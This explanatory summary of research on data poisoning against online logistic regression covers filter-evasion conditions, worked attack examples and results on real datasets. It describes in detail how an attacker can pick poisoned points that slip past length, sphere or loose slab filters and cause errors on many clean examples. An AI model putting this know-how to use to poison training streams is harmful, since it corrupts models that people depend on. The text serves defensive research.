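In online learning, a model may keep training indefinitely, updating its weights after each new example. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* examines whether an attacker who inserts points into the stream of examples can steer a logistic regression model to chosen target weights, despite a filter built from clean data.

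For the logistic loss, an example (x, y) always moves the weights in the direction yx, and moves them further if the model fits the example badly. After any stream, the total change in the weights is therefore a sum of positive multiples of yx for the accepted points. If no such sum leads from the initial weights to the target, the attacker cannot reach that target with any number of points, in any order. The paper's theorem formalises this by showing that no attack can reach the target if some convex set contains every accepted yx but no point on the ray from zero in the target's direction.

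A slab filter can meet this condition. With class means at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and a threshold of 6, accepted points labelled +1 have a first feature of at least 0.5, and those labelled −1 have a first feature of at most −0.5. Every accepted point then raises the first weight, so no attack can push it below its starting value. If the threshold is above 8, the slab also accepts the origin and points around it. The attacker can then move the weights in any direction and get close to any target quickly, since each tenfold reduction in the remaining distance takes roughly the same number of extra points.

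A filter that only limits the length of x always accepts points near zero, so it can slow such an attack but never prevent it. A sphere filter has the same weakness if its radius is larger than the distance from zero to the nearer class mean.

The theorem rules out particular targets, but it doesn't limit the error. In the slab example, an attacker could add many points at (0.5, 5) with label +1. Each raises the second weight ten times as much as the first. Once the weights are close to that ratio, the model gives a negative score to a test point at (2, −1), even though that point lies near the mean of the positive class.

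In experiments on four datasets, the attacker tried to reverse the model learned from clean data. The slab filter blocked the attacks over the widest range of thresholds, even when it kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The boundaries between successful and failed attacks did not always match the theory, partly because an attack that is possible in principle may need more points than the attacker has.

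### Errors made along the way

An online learner makes predictions throughout the stream, so the defender also cares about mistakes made before the end. The same paper gives two examples in which the attacker may add one point for every ten clean ones, the step size is 1, and a filter limits the length of x to 1.

In the first case, x is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. The model learns the whole rule from every clean example, so it recovers quickly, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples.

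In the second case, the data has 10,000 features, and each clean example has only one that is not zero. When the weights are near zero, a clean example moves one weight by about 0.5, so ten of them raise the weights by an average of 0.0005. One poisoned point can spread its length over all the features and lower every weight by about 0.005, ten times as much. The paper proves that, with probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

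The pattern was similar on real data when 10% of the stream was poisoned. Attacks did the least harm on a breast-cancer dataset with nine features and the most on film reviews, where they could cause more errors than there were poisoned points. Filters usually worked best when they kept 70% or 90% of the stream, because stricter filters discarded too much of the clean data that helps the model recover.

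### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who watches an online learner can choose each poisoned point after seeing how the earlier ones changed the model. Sosnin and colleagues say that their threat model covers such attackers because it assumes full knowledge of the data and of the weights at every step. If the clean data and the random seed are fixed, the attacker can calculate the whole run in advance, so watching it gives no advantage. However, the exact program gives each tampered point one value for the entire run, so it does not cover an attacker who edits a stored point again between two passes. The interval methods do cover this attacker, because they find the worst change afresh at each step.

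Adapting does help an attacker when a guarantee concerns future data. Suppose random clean data give a test point a score of 0.9 or −0.9, equally often, and poison can move the score by 1 in either direction. An attacker who must choose the direction in advance changes the prediction half the time, while one who sees the score first can change it every time. A certificate that averages over future data but assumes the attacker commits in advance would therefore understate the risk. *Keeping up with Dynamic Attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) addresses certification against attackers who adapt.
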